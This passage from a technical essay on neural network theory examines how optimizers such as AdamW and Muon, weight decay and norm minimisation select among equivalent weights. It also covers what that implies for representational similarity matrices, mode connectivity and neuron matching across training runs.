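Adam includes the L2 penalty's gradient, λθ, in its averages, so it also divides that gradient by √v. Suppose the gradients of two weights have typical sizes of 10 and 0.1, and λθ is much smaller than both. The penalty shrinks the first weight by a fraction ηλ/10 per step and the second by 10ηλ, which is 100 times as fast. AdamW shrinks both weights by the same fraction, ηλ, per step.

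If Adam with an L2 penalty converges, we would expect the gradient of the penalised loss to be zero at the limit, which requires every ReLU neuron to be balanced. AdamW has a different limit condition. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem

minimise L(θ) subject to |θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight i.

The theorem requires step sizes that never increase and whose sum is infinite. Adam's two memory settings must also satisfy β₁ ≤ β₂ < 1, as the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999 do. Xie and Li give an example with β₁ > β₂ in which AdamW converges to a point that the theorem would otherwise rule out.

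Sign descent shows where the bound comes from. One step with decay is

θᵢ′ = (1 − ηλ)θᵢ − η·sign(gᵢ).

At each step, weight decay shrinks a weight by ηλ|θᵢ| and the gradient moves it by at most η, so any weight with magnitude above 1/λ shrinks. A weight can stay at magnitude 1/λ if the gradient keeps pushing it away from zero. A smaller weight can settle only where its gradient is zero, with small steps in both directions cancelling the decay.

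This bound does little to determine which of the equivalent weights training selects. With λ = 0.1, every weight must lie between −10 and 10. The gradient is zero everywhere on the curve wa = 6, so all points on it with w between 0.6 and 10 satisfy the KKT conditions. An L2 penalty would allow only balanced weights.

The training path can still lead to balanced weights. In the one-neuron example with positive weights, the gradient part of each sign-descent step changes w and a by the same amount, and the decay multiplies both by 1 − ηλ. Each step therefore multiplies the gap w − a by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the gap halves about every 6,900 steps. This argument no longer applies with several incoming weights, because the signs of the gradients can differ.

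Gradient noise usually keeps the weights far below the bound. In the random-walk model of Kosson and colleagues, AdamW brings a vector of C weights to a norm of about

√(ηC/(2λ)).

For η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a typical weight is about 0.07, compared with a limit of 10. The formula doesn't involve the size of the gradients, because Adam has already divided by it. With an L2 penalty in place of decoupled decay, the equilibrium norm depends on the gradients.

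Kosson and colleagues state this norm for weights whose scale is removed by normalisation. If it also holds roughly for the query and key matrices, Q and K, AdamW should bring them to similar norms, because they have the same number of entries. That could help explain why Kim found their norms so close in released models, but so could their similar initial norms. Equal norms are also a much weaker condition than QQᵀ = KKᵀ.

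### Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It averages past gradients and factors the average as UΣWᵀ, where U and W contain the singular directions and Σ the singular values. It then steps along −UWᵀ, so the step has the same size in every singular direction with a nonzero singular value. For example, if the average is diag(3, 0.1), the step is −η·diag(1, 1), where η is the learning rate.

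Rotating the rows or columns of the gradient matrix rotates Muon's step in the same way, so Muon has no preferred coordinates. Like gradient descent, it therefore doesn't favor any particular internal rotation of an attention head. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that switching to Muon was not enough to prevent outliers in the residual stream, although we would expect an optimizer without preferred coordinates to prevent them. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, excess kurtosis was about 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon.

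Park and colleagues' Muon setup still had two features that depend on the coordinates. It trained the embeddings with Adam, as is common with Muon, and its normalisation layers gave each coordinate its own scale. They gave each normalisation layer a single scale and inserted trainable matrices next to the embeddings, which can spread large values over many coordinates. Either change alone reduced the outliers, and both together lowered the excess kurtosis to 0.04. Outliers still did not appear when they extended training from 100 billion to a trillion tokens. Elhage and colleagues had made a similar change to normalisation while using Adam throughout, but their outliers remained. Evidently, one part of training that favours certain coordinates can be enough to produce outliers.

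Under Muon, weight decay instead limits each weight matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value and the most it can stretch a vector. In *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove that Muon with decoupled weight decay converges to KKT points of a constrained problem, minimising the loss while keeping every matrix's spectral norm at most 1/λ. The theorem requires smoothness conditions and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. If a matrix starts outside the bound, its excess is multiplied by at most 1 − ηλ at each step.

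Muon's bound is stricter than AdamW's for the same λ, because no entry of a matrix can exceed its spectral norm. With λ = 0.1, a 100 × 100 matrix with every entry equal to 10 satisfies AdamW's bound, but its spectral norm is 1,000, which exceeds Muon's limit of 10. *LionMuon* (2026) alternates Muon steps with sign-based steps, so its weights can leave the smaller region that Muon allows.

AdamW's bound can rule out some rotations of an attention head if the head's weights are large enough to reach the bound. With λ = 0.1, for example, it allows a row of weights (10, 10), but not the row of about (0, 14.1) produced by rotating it 45 degrees. Muon's bound is on the spectral norm, which rotation never changes, so it allows either every rotation of a given Q and K or none.

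## Does choosing the smallest-norm weights fix the hidden representations?

Choosing the smallest-norm weights does not fully fix the hidden representations. Even at the smallest norm, the hidden activity of a linear network can be rotated, and ReLU neurons with parallel weights can divide their combined contribution to the output in any proportion. Neither change affects the representational similarity matrix (RSM), so the RSM can be unique even when the weights are not. It is always unique for two-layer linear networks, but for ReLU networks with one hidden layer it is unique only under extra conditions.

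The RSM is HᵀH, where each column of H is the hidden response to one input. Suppose the linear network that copies two inputs to two outputs has hidden activity (x₁, x₂). Its hidden responses to the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then each have an inner product of 1 with themselves and 0 with each other. Rotating the hidden activity by 45 degrees changes how every neuron responds but doesn't change these inner products. If the hidden activity is instead (x₁ + x₂, x₂), the responses are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have an inner product of 1 with each other. The two inputs now look related in the hidden layer, although the network's outputs are the same as before.

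### Four classes of linear solution

Braun and colleagues consider every choice of W₁ and W₂ that gives the two-layer linear network W₂W₁x the lowest possible squared error on a training set. The training inputs are the columns of a matrix X. They distinguish four partly overlapping classes of these solutions.

| Class | What it minimises, besides the training error | RSM |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost any |
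| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost any |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |

To see how the classes differ, suppose that the target depends only on the first of three input coordinates, that the second varies without affecting the target, and that the third is always zero in training. In a general solution, the output can depend on the third coordinate in any way, because that coordinate is always zero in the training data. In a least-squares solution, the output does not depend on the third coordinate, but hidden neurons may respond to all three if the second layer cancels the unwanted parts. At the minimum representation norm, the hidden layer does not respond to the second coordinate, but its weights from the third can take any value because they never affect a training response. At the minimum weight norm, the hidden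 layer's weights from the second and third coordinates are all zero.

A smaller example shows what happens to the RSM. Item A has input (1, 0) and target (1, 0), and item B has input (1, 1) and target (0, 1). The items overlap in their inputs but not in their targets. All four networks below compute the same function.

| Hidden layer | A·A | A·B | B·B | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
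| Repeats the inputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Maps A to (1, 0) and B to (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Minimum representation norm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Minimum weight norm | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

Any two hidden responses that aren't parallel can solve this task, so A and B can have any lengths and almost any angle between them. At the minimum representation norm, the RSM depends only on the targets, and A and B are unrelated. At the minimum weight norm, some of the overlap between the inputs remains in the hidden responses.

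The uniqueness follows from balance. Smallest-norm weights satisfy W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, so if M = W₂W₁ is the function,

MᵀM = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

W₁ᵀW₁ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its square determines it uniquely. Therefore W₁ᵀW₁ = (MᵀM)^(1/2), and the RSM is Xᵀ(MᵀM)^(1/2)X. For the minimum representation norm, the same argument with H in place of W₁ shows that the RSM is the square root of the matrix of inner products between the network's outputs. In both cases the hidden responses are unique up to rotation and reflection. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific, because the training data fully determine their RSM, and call the others task-agnostic.

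The argument relies only on balance, so it gives the RSM of any balanced two-layer linear network, including one that doesn't fit its data. Two networks can have identical RSMs but compute different functions, even when each has the smallest norm for its function, because rotating a network's outputs leaves MᵀM unchanged.

This matters when comparing networks by their hidden layers. Braun and colleagues let the weights of small networks vary randomly within each class of solutions, on a task with six inputs, two outputs and four examples. Whenever a least-squares network was compared with another network, the correlation between their representational similarity matrices (RSMs) fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two computed the same function. The correlation stayed constant when both networks came from the minimum-norm classes. But the RSMs of a minimum-weight-norm network and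 a minimum-representation-norm network were only imperfectly correlated, even when the networks computed the same function.

Another common test is to predict one hidden layer's activity from another's by linear regression. In these simulations, how well this worked depended mainly on the class of the networks and much less on whether they computed the same function. Task-agnostic layers were the best predictors because they also carry input information that the task doesn't need. A high score can therefore result from a layer retaining all the input information, so it is weak evidence of a shared computation.

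### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Why would a network have a task-specific representation if so many others work equally well? Braun and colleagues look for an advantage by adding random noise to solved networks. Independent noise of variance σ² in the inputs raises the expected loss by

(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖².

Robustness to input noise depends only on the function the network computes, so it favours the least-squares function but no particular way of representing it. The same is true of accuracy on new data.

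Noise in the weights is different. An error in W₂ does more damage when the hidden responses are large, and an error in W₁ does more damage when W₂ is large. With suitably scaled noise in the two layers, the expected loss is, apart from constants,

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖².

Only minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise this. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, these are also the minimum-weight-norm solutions. In the one-neuron example, adding independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 to both weights gives an expected squared output error at x = 1 of 0.37 for (1, 6), 0.13 for (2, 3) and 0.12 for (√6, √6).

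Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure towards such robustness could explain why brains and artificial networks often represent a task in similar ways. The theorem identifies the most robust weights, but not a process that selects them. Adding fresh noise to the weights at every training step would select them, because the expected loss would then include the penalty. SGD noise differs from this because it depends on the inputs and the errors.

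The ReLU experiments point the same way as the linear theory. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST from eight random initialisations with small weights. They then changed each trained network in four ways that preserve its outputs on the training images:

- They rescaled neurons by a constant factor.
- They added neurons with random incoming weights and no outgoing weights.
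- They duplicated neurons and halved the outgoing weights of both copies.
- They altered input weights in directions that never occur in the training images.

With almost no noise, none of the changes affected the test error. Under input noise, only the last change raised it. Under weight noise, the last change had no effect, but the other three made the error rise faster than in the original networks. Duplication raised it the least of the three, which Braun and colleagues attribute to the noise averaging out between copies.

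The method of duplication probably contributed to the loss of robustness. Halving only the outgoing weights raises a balanced neuron's sum of squares by 25%, whereas dividing all the weights of both copies by √2 would have left it unchanged. The experiment shows that the trained networks were more robust than these particular alternatives, but not that they had the smallest norm or the greatest possible robustness.

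In a separate test, Braun and colleagues reshaped the hidden responses to 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted class of every training image. That constraint is looser than preserving the function, but changes that preserved the function exactly were also enough to make the RSM stop resembling the task.

### How spare neurons change the RSM

Theiss and colleagues explain this freedom for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. An RSM is the sum of one table per neuron. Each table contains the products of the neuron's responses to each pair of inputs, so if v lists those responses, the table is vvᵀ. All weight changes that preserve the function affect these lists only by adding new ones, duplicating or scaling existing ones, or undoing such changes.

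In a ReLU network, the lists fall into two groups. Wherever the function has a kink, at least one neuron must have its boundary there. Theiss and colleagues call the contribution of the neurons on these boundaries essential. All other neurons are auxiliary: their effects on the output either vanish or combine into something without a kink. The RSM is then

Σ γₗfₗfₗᵀ + Σ γₖuₖuₖᵀ,

where the lists fₗ are essential and the lists uₖ are auxiliary. Rescaling can give the weights γ any positive values without changing the function.

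Suppose a network computes 6·ReLU(x) with one balanced neuron. The neuron responds to the inputs 1 and 2 but not to −1, so the hidden representations of 1 and 2 have an inner product of 12, and the other pairs have 0. Now add the neuron ReLU(20 − 10x) with an outgoing weight of zero, which leaves the output unchanged. It responds to −1, 1 and 2 with 30, 10 and 0, so the inner product for −1 and 1 rises to 300, making them by far the most similar pair in the RSM.

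Each spare neuron can contribute another such table. A wider network can also keep any RSM that a narrower one had by leaving the extra neuron at zero. So if we fix the function and correlate the network's RSM with a reference, such as brain recordings, the range of possible correlations never shrinks as the network widens. Theiss and colleagues prove that the range grows with every added neuron until it reaches a limit that is the same for every function.

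With enough spare neurons, the correlation with any reference can often be brought as close as desired to 1 or to −1. This is possible whenever the inputs are affinely independent, meaning that no input is a weighted combination of the others with weights summing to 1, as is typical of a small set of images with many pixels. For P such inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 spare neurons are enough, which is 44 for ten images.

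Relationships between inputs limit which RSMs a network can have. With inputs −1, 0 and 1, a ReLU neuron that responds to both −1 and 1 must also respond to 0, with the average of the two responses. In a ReLU network, the inner product between the representations of −1 and 1 therefore cannot exceed the average of the inner products for the pairs (−1, 0) and (0, 1). As a result, the network's RSM can never correlate positively with a reference RSM in which −1 and 1 are alike and 0 is unrelated to both.

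Theiss and colleagues use these results to dispute Cao and Yamins's argument that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks trained on them should become more alike. If networks grow along with their tasks, they can keep enough spare neurons for their RSMs to differ as much as before.

### The RSM at the smallest norm

Choosing the smallest norm removes the auxiliary part whenever the essential neurons can compute the whole function by themselves. For each boundary q where the function has a kink, define

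β_q = Σ ‖wⱼ‖aⱼ,

summed over the neurons on that boundary, with the bias included in wⱼ. The function determines β_q, because β_q measures how sharply the outputs bend there.

As shown earlier, a neuron's squared weights sum to at least 2‖w‖‖a‖, with equality when the neuron is balanced. Over the neurons on one boundary, the products ‖wⱼ‖‖aⱼ‖ sum to at least ‖β_q‖, with equality when their outgoing weights point in the same direction. The network's squared weights therefore sum to at least 2Σ‖β_q‖. To reach this bound, the weights of any auxiliary neurons must also be zero.

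Let f_q⁺ and f_q⁻ be the response lists of two neurons on boundary q that face opposite ways and have incoming weights of norm 1. Theiss and colleagues prove that if some network of the given width reaches the bound, the RSMs of all smallest-norm networks have the form

Σ_q ‖β_q‖ [t_q f_q⁺(f_q⁺)ᵀ + (1 − t_q) f_q⁻(f_q⁻)ᵀ].

The number t_q, between 0 and 1, is the share of β_q that comes from neurons facing the first way. Each boundary now contributes to the RSM in proportion to its effect on the function.

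The feasibility condition concerns the part of the function without kinks. Since ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z, turning a neuron round leaves the kink in place but reverses the linear term. Let w_q be the unit vector of weights and bias for the first direction, let x̄ be the input with a 1 appended, and let r(x) be what remains of the function after subtracting the terms in |z|. The shares must satisfy

½ Σ_q (2t_q − 1) β_q (w_q·x̄) = r(x) for every x.

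The network must also have enough neurons, because a boundary with a share strictly between 0 and 1 needs two. The function f(x) = x fails the condition because it has no kinks, which makes the bound zero, and no ReLU network can compute x with all its weights at zero. The theorem doesn't determine which RSM such a function has at the smallest norm.

If the matrices β_q w_qᵀ are linearly independent, at most one set of shares satisfies the equation. The smallest-norm RSM is then unique and stays the same in wider networks. The matrices can't be linearly independent if the function has too many kinks. With 784 inputs and one output, for instance, at most 785 of them can be.

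The tent function max(0, 1 − |x|) has one input and three kinks, so it breaks the condition. We can write it as

ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

or turn all three neurons round and get the same function. Both versions have the same smallest norm, with squared weights summing to about 9.66. In the first, all three neurons respond to x = 2 and none to x = −2. In the second, it is the other way round. With three to five neurons, these are the only two smallest-norm RSMs. With six or more, the network can mix the two versions in any proportion.

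Linear dependence doesn't always produce such alternatives. When each boundary has one neuron, the feasibility equation implies that a second set of shares exists only if some non-negative multiples of the vectors aⱼwⱼ, not all zero, add up to zero. For the tent, the vectors are (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, −1), which add up to zero.

A unique RSM does not determine how individual neurons respond. The three ways of dividing 6·ReLU(x) between two neurons, described earlier for weight decay, give different responses at x = 1, but the squared responses add up to 6 in all three cases, so the RSM is the same. An observer could therefore work out how similarly the hidden layer represents any two inputs without knowing whether one neuron or two respond to them.

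For ReLU networks, minimising the representation norm instead can fail. If a network computes ReLU(x − 2) and the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, its neuron outputs zero on all of them, so scaling up the incoming weights does not increase the norm. The outgoing weight can then shrink towards zero without reaching it, so no minimum exists.

### Six networks for one task

Theiss and colleagues illustrate the theory with XOR, a task with four inputs (±1, ±1) in which the network must decide whether the two signs differ. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons, using Adam from random initial weights. Of these, 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹², and they fell into six types. Three types depend only on x₂ − x₁ and the other three only on x₁ + x₂. The two most common types, with 83 and 88 networks, compute, up to scale,

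|x₂ − x₁| − 1 and 1 − |x₁ + x₂|.

A positive output means that the signs differ. The two functions agree on the four training inputs up to scale but not elsewhere.

All six types satisfy the conditions for a unique smallest-norm RSM, so that RSM stays the same however many neurons we add. If the weights don't have to have the smallest norm, the function only weakly constrains the RSM. Theiss and colleagues took a network from one family and added an unused neuron copied from the other. After they duplicated and scaled up that neuron, the network's RSM closely resembled the other family's, though the network still computed exactly the same function.

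The task and the smallest norm together don't determine which of the six functions a network computes, because the two common types tie for the smallest norm. If we scale all six to give outputs of the same size on the four inputs and leave out the output bias, the squared weights sum to 4 for each of these two types and to about 7.46 for each of the others. In one of the common types, the hidden layer responds only to the inputs whose signs differ, and in the other only to those whose signs match.

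### Which RSM training reaches

Neither Braun and colleagues nor Theiss and colleagues prove that a training algorithm reaches the smallest-norm weights. They compare solutions without assuming how a network reached them. For linear networks, other results supply much of the missing proof. Gradient flow with weight decay drives the matrix C = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ to zero, which makes the weights balanced, and balanced weights give the RSM derived above.

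Without weight decay, C keeps its initial value, and the RSM depends on it. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve gradient flow exactly for two-layer linear networks in which C is a multiple c of the identity matrix. They assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. If training converges to the best fit, a direction in which the target map has singular value s appears in the RSM with strength

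(c + √(c² + 4s²))/2.

This is the formula for a single neuron's squared incoming norm, with s in place of the product p. For a target with singular values 4 and 1, it gives:

| c | Strength of the first direction | Strength of the second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.40 | 10.10 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| −10 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 14.2 |

When the first layer starts much larger than the second, the hidden layer hardly distinguishes the directions that matter for the task from those that matter less. When the first layer starts much smaller, the hidden responses are weak but exaggerate the difference. In a task that places living things in a hierarchy, Dominé and colleagues found that the RSM reproduced the hierarchy at c = 0 and approached the identity matrix for large positive c. They also proved that a common initialisation rule nearly satisfies their assumption about C in very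 wide networks. The function and c then determine the RSM, even though the weights don't have the smallest norm.

SGD noise can also lead to a unique RSM, though generally a different one. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) stated and tested the theorem that Ziyin and Chuang later explained. In the test, two deep linear networks trained separately on randomly transformed MNIST images ended with perfectly aligned representations in every pair of layers.

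For ReLU networks, balance isn't enough. The network must also have no active auxiliary neurons, and neurons on the same boundary must not offset each other. The earlier balanced network that computes 3·ReLU(x) as 4·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has an RSM five thirds as large as it would be at the smallest norm. In a network with several boundaries, such cancellation at one of them would distort the relative similarities between inputs as well as the RSM's overall scale.

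Leftover imbalance distorts the RSM most through the weakest neurons. In the network discussed earlier, with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, the usual initialisation gives each neuron an imbalance of about 1.59. Under gradient flow without weight decay, a neuron with a final product ‖w‖‖a‖ of 6 then enters the RSM with weight 6.85 instead of 6, while one with a product of 0.5 enters with 1.73 instead of 0.5. The stronger neuron therefore counts about four times as much as the weaker one, instead of twelve times.

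Unused neurons can matter even more. Suppose ten neurons, each with a product of 6, compute the function, and the outgoing weights of the other ninety have fallen to nearly zero. The incoming weights of the ninety still have a squared norm of about 1.59 per neuron, or 143 in total, compared with 68 for the ten. Weight decay would reduce this squared norm at the same rate as the imbalance, so after one half-life the unused neurons would still contribute about 72.

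## Do separately trained networks end at the same weights?

Two runs of the same training recipe usually learn slightly different functions, so their weights would differ however training selects among weights that compute the same function. Comparing the two sets of weights therefore can't easily show whether the recipe favours particular weights.

Suppose one run of the one-neuron example learns 6·ReLU(x) and ends at (2.449, 2.449), while another learns 6.1·ReLU(x) and ends at (2.470, 2.470). The weights differ, but each run ended at balanced weights for the function it learned. A fair test would compare each run's weights with those the rule predicts for that function.

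The functions can also differ much more than this. In the XOR experiment described earlier, the two most common solutions share no neuron directions. Ziyin and Chuang's theorem on aligned linear networks assumes that both networks learn the best linear map, so their functions don't differ.

### Undoing the relabelling

Even when two runs learn the same function, we need to relabel their neurons before we can compare their weights. Suppose one network computes 6|x| with incoming weights √6 and −√6 and two outgoing weights of √6, and a second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Averaging the networks weight by weight gives incoming weights of zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If we first swap the two neurons in one network, the averaged network computes 6|x|.

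In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) compared large networks by reordering the neurons of one to match the other as closely as possible, then measuring the loss along the straight line between the two weight settings. The loss barrier is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss at its ends. If the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the networks linearly mode connected. Entezari and colleagues had conjectured in 2021 that most networks trained with SGD are linearly mode connected after a suitable reordering.

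Finding the best order is easy for one hidden layer but NP-hard for more, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore improved the order one layer at a time until no further change helped. The barrier disappeared for networks trained on MNIST and for very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, reordering lowered the barrier by 67%. Barriers also remained for ResNets of ordinary width and for networks early in training.

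For one task, Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering of hidden units can connect by a low-loss line. So when separately trained networks can be connected this way, the architecture alone can't explain it, and training must favour solutions that can be connected.

Connected networks can still have different weights. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths and matched them in pairs. At 16 times the usual width, moving a network 10% of the way towards its matched partner raised its test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving it equally far towards an unmatched partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving it in a random direction made almost no difference. The matched networks must have had different weights, because mixing identical networks would have changed nothing.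 At the usual width and at twice that width, the barriers stayed large even after matching.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) summarises the general pattern that connections after matching improve as networks get wider and worsen as they get deeper. But a high barrier doesn't prove that two runs learned different neurons, because the search may have missed a good ordering. A three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orderings of its neurons.

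Averaging can also weaken the signal that reaches later layers. If the inputs to two matched neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 75% of that variance. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) credits Jordan and colleagues with showing that this loss of variance can remain after matching, and with a repair that rescales the merged network's activations. Part of a barrier may therefore come from the averaging rather than from the two networks having learned different neurons.

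### Rescaling before matching

In ReLU networks, differences in scale can make the matching itself go wrong. Suppose two networks both compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with these weights:

| Neuron | Network A: incoming, outgoing | Network B: incoming, outgoing |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to x₁ | (1, 0), 1 | (¼, 0), 4 |
| Responds to x₂ | (0, ¼), 4 | (0, 1), 1 |

Weight matching chooses the neuron order with the largest total inner product between the two sets of weights. The correct pairing gives 8.5, but the wrong pairing gives 17 because it multiplies the two outgoing weights of 4 together. The algorithm would therefore match neurons that respond to different inputs.

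Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, avoid this by rescaling first. Starting from the first layer, they divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the norm of the incoming weights, and multiply its outgoing weights by that norm. They then match neurons by the directions of their incoming weights. In the example, this makes the two networks identical. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) uses a similar procedure and points out that it removes rescaling exactly but relabelling only approximately, because the matching algorithms don't always find the best order.

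After these steps, Pittorino and colleagues could connect almost all the solutions they found by paths with nearly zero training error, although the paths often needed a bend. They discarded the scales because they wanted to compare functions, but the scales are part of the evidence about which of the equivalent weights training selects. We can therefore use the rescaled weights to match the neurons, then compare the original weights. In the example, the two networks compute the same function, but their weights differ even after matching, because the neuron that responds to x₁ has an incoming norm of 1 in network A and ¼ in network B.

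Without rescaling, even a correct matching can leave a barrier between networks that compute the same function. The weights (1, 6) and (6, 1) both give 6·ReLU(x), but their average, (3.5, 3.5), gives 12.25·ReLU(x).

### Merging networks that don't match

A low barrier can also be misleading. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged the weights of pairs of networks without matching their neurons. The networks were 16 times their usual width, or 32 times for ResNet-20. The table gives the drop in accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points, averaged over three merges.

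| Network and data | Without matching | With matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Accuracy stayed high even when Ito and colleagues shuffled the neurons at random before averaging, so matching them wasn't necessary. The results varied too much between merges to show that matching does harm.

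Averaging two networks' weights can preserve the class they predict, even without matching the neurons in one to those in the other. Suppose network A computes 6·ReLU(x) with its first neuron, whose input and output weights are both √6, while its second neuron's weights are zero. Network B computes the same function with its second neuron, and its first neuron's weights are zero. The averaged network contains both active neurons with their weights halved to √6/2, and together they compute 3·ReLU(x). This is half the original output, but halving all of a classifier's outputs doesn't change which class scores highest.

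Ito and colleagues found that in wide networks, each layer of the merged network responds almost in proportion to the sum of the two original layers' responses. The merged network therefore makes nearly the same predictions as an ensemble, which averages the outputs of the two networks. This requires weight matrices with few strong directions, because then the two networks hardly interfere with each other. With weaker weight decay, the matrices had more strong directions and merging failed. Ito and colleagues also had to multiply the merged network's outputs by a constant to bring the loss barrier close to zero, although this scaling didn't affect accuracy.

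Comparing activations avoids this problem but needs its own control. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) pairs neurons from two models if each correlates most strongly with the other. Shuffling the inputs to one model removed any real correspondence, but the procedure still found roughly 20 to 100 pairs. A count of matched neurons is therefore informative only when compared with such a baseline.

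### Giving neurons fixed roles

Bürgin and colleagues ask what would make separate runs put the same feature in the same numbered neuron, so that no matching is needed. They fix some of a layer's weights in advance and use the same fixed weights in every run. The layer's weight matrix becomes

F + D ⊙ W,

where training changes only W, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. F contains the fixed weights, and D usually contains zeros at their positions and ones elsewhere. Swapping two neurons then generally requires changing F or D, which training can't do, so the exact permutation symmetry disappears.

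Whether the neurons become distinguishable in practice depends on the data. Bürgin and colleagues define a neuron's effective function class as the set of functions it can compute on the inputs it receives. Weight decay and the implicit preference for small norms should steer each feature to a neuron that can compute it with trainable weights of small norm.

One of their examples has two signals, s and t, which reach the layer as the four numbers (s, 0.1s, t, 0.1t). Neuron 1 receives only the first and fourth numbers, and neuron 2 only the second and third. Each neuron can compute either ReLU(s) or ReLU(t), so their effective function classes are the same. But neuron 1 needs a weight of 1 for ReLU(s) and 10 for ReLU(t), while neuron 2 needs 10 for ReLU(s) and 1 for ReLU(t). The sum of squared weights is therefore 2 when neuron 1 computes ReLU(s) and neuron 2 computes ReLU(t), and 200 when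 they swap.

If the input is (s, s, t, t) instead, each neuron can compute either function with a weight of 1. The two neurons can then swap functions without changing the size of their weights, even though they still receive different input numbers and the architecture has no exact permutation symmetry. Approximate equivalences of this kind are common when the input numbers are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are.

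Large fixed weights in F separate the neurons better. The penalty for swapping two neurons is then roughly proportional to the squared distance between their fixed weights, counting only directions in which the data vary. If the data vary in k directions, the m neurons of a layer share a k-dimensional space, so the smallest distance between any two shrinks roughly like m^(−2/k) as the layer widens. Bürgin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with five classes, using layers of 64 neurons, and averaged pairs of networks without first matching their neurons.

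| Directions of variation, k | 64^(−2/k) | Training accuracy lost at the midpoint (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 15.7 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 6.1 |

Each result comes from only two pairs of networks, but the trend agrees with the theory.

They also trained fully connected networks with 512 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST, and ResNet-20 networks with eight times the usual width on CIFAR-10. For each pair of runs, they paired neurons in the best order they could find, in the original order and in random orders, and compared how well the paired neurons' responses correlated. With large fixed weights, the original order was nearly as good as the best one. When the fixed weights were all zero, the original order did no better than a random one in the fully connected networks, and averaging without matching produced a large barrier. Matching lowered that barrier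 about as much as it did in ordinary networks. The runs had evidently learned similar features but put them in different neurons, even though the architecture no longer allowed neurons to be swapped without changing the function.

The method worked less well for a small transformer that classifies images. Large fixed weights substantially raised accuracy at the midpoint, but it stayed well below that of the original networks. Bürgin and colleagues suggest that the remaining freedom inside attention heads may be one reason. They also expect that fixed weights strong enough to give every neuron a stable role make some features hard to learn.

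These experiments concern only the labels of neurons. Because correlations ignore scale, they don't test whether separate runs end at the same point on a rescaling orbit.

### Students of a known network

Researchers can remove most of the difference between the functions that separate networks compute by training them all, as students, to imitate the outputs of one fixed network, the teacher. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) used this set-up in *Expand-and-Cluster* to recover the teacher's weights, and they could check the results because they already knew those weights.

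Students the same size as the teacher often get stuck at a nonzero loss. For one teacher with four inputs and four hidden neurons, none of 20 such students reached zero loss. Martinelli and colleagues therefore make the students several times wider, which makes an accurate fit easier to find but leaves spare neurons. They then pool the neurons of all the students and group them by their incoming weights. Neurons that copy a teacher neuron recur across students, whereas the incoming weights of spare neurons mostly point in directions that vary between students. The researchers turn each large, tight group into a single neuron of the reconstructed network, then train that network further.

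The method recovered 118 of 150 artificial teachers designed to be difficult, using students four times as wide as the teacher. The activation function had no sign or scaling symmetry. The recovered network had exactly the right number of neurons in 111 of the 118 cases and at most four too many in the other seven.

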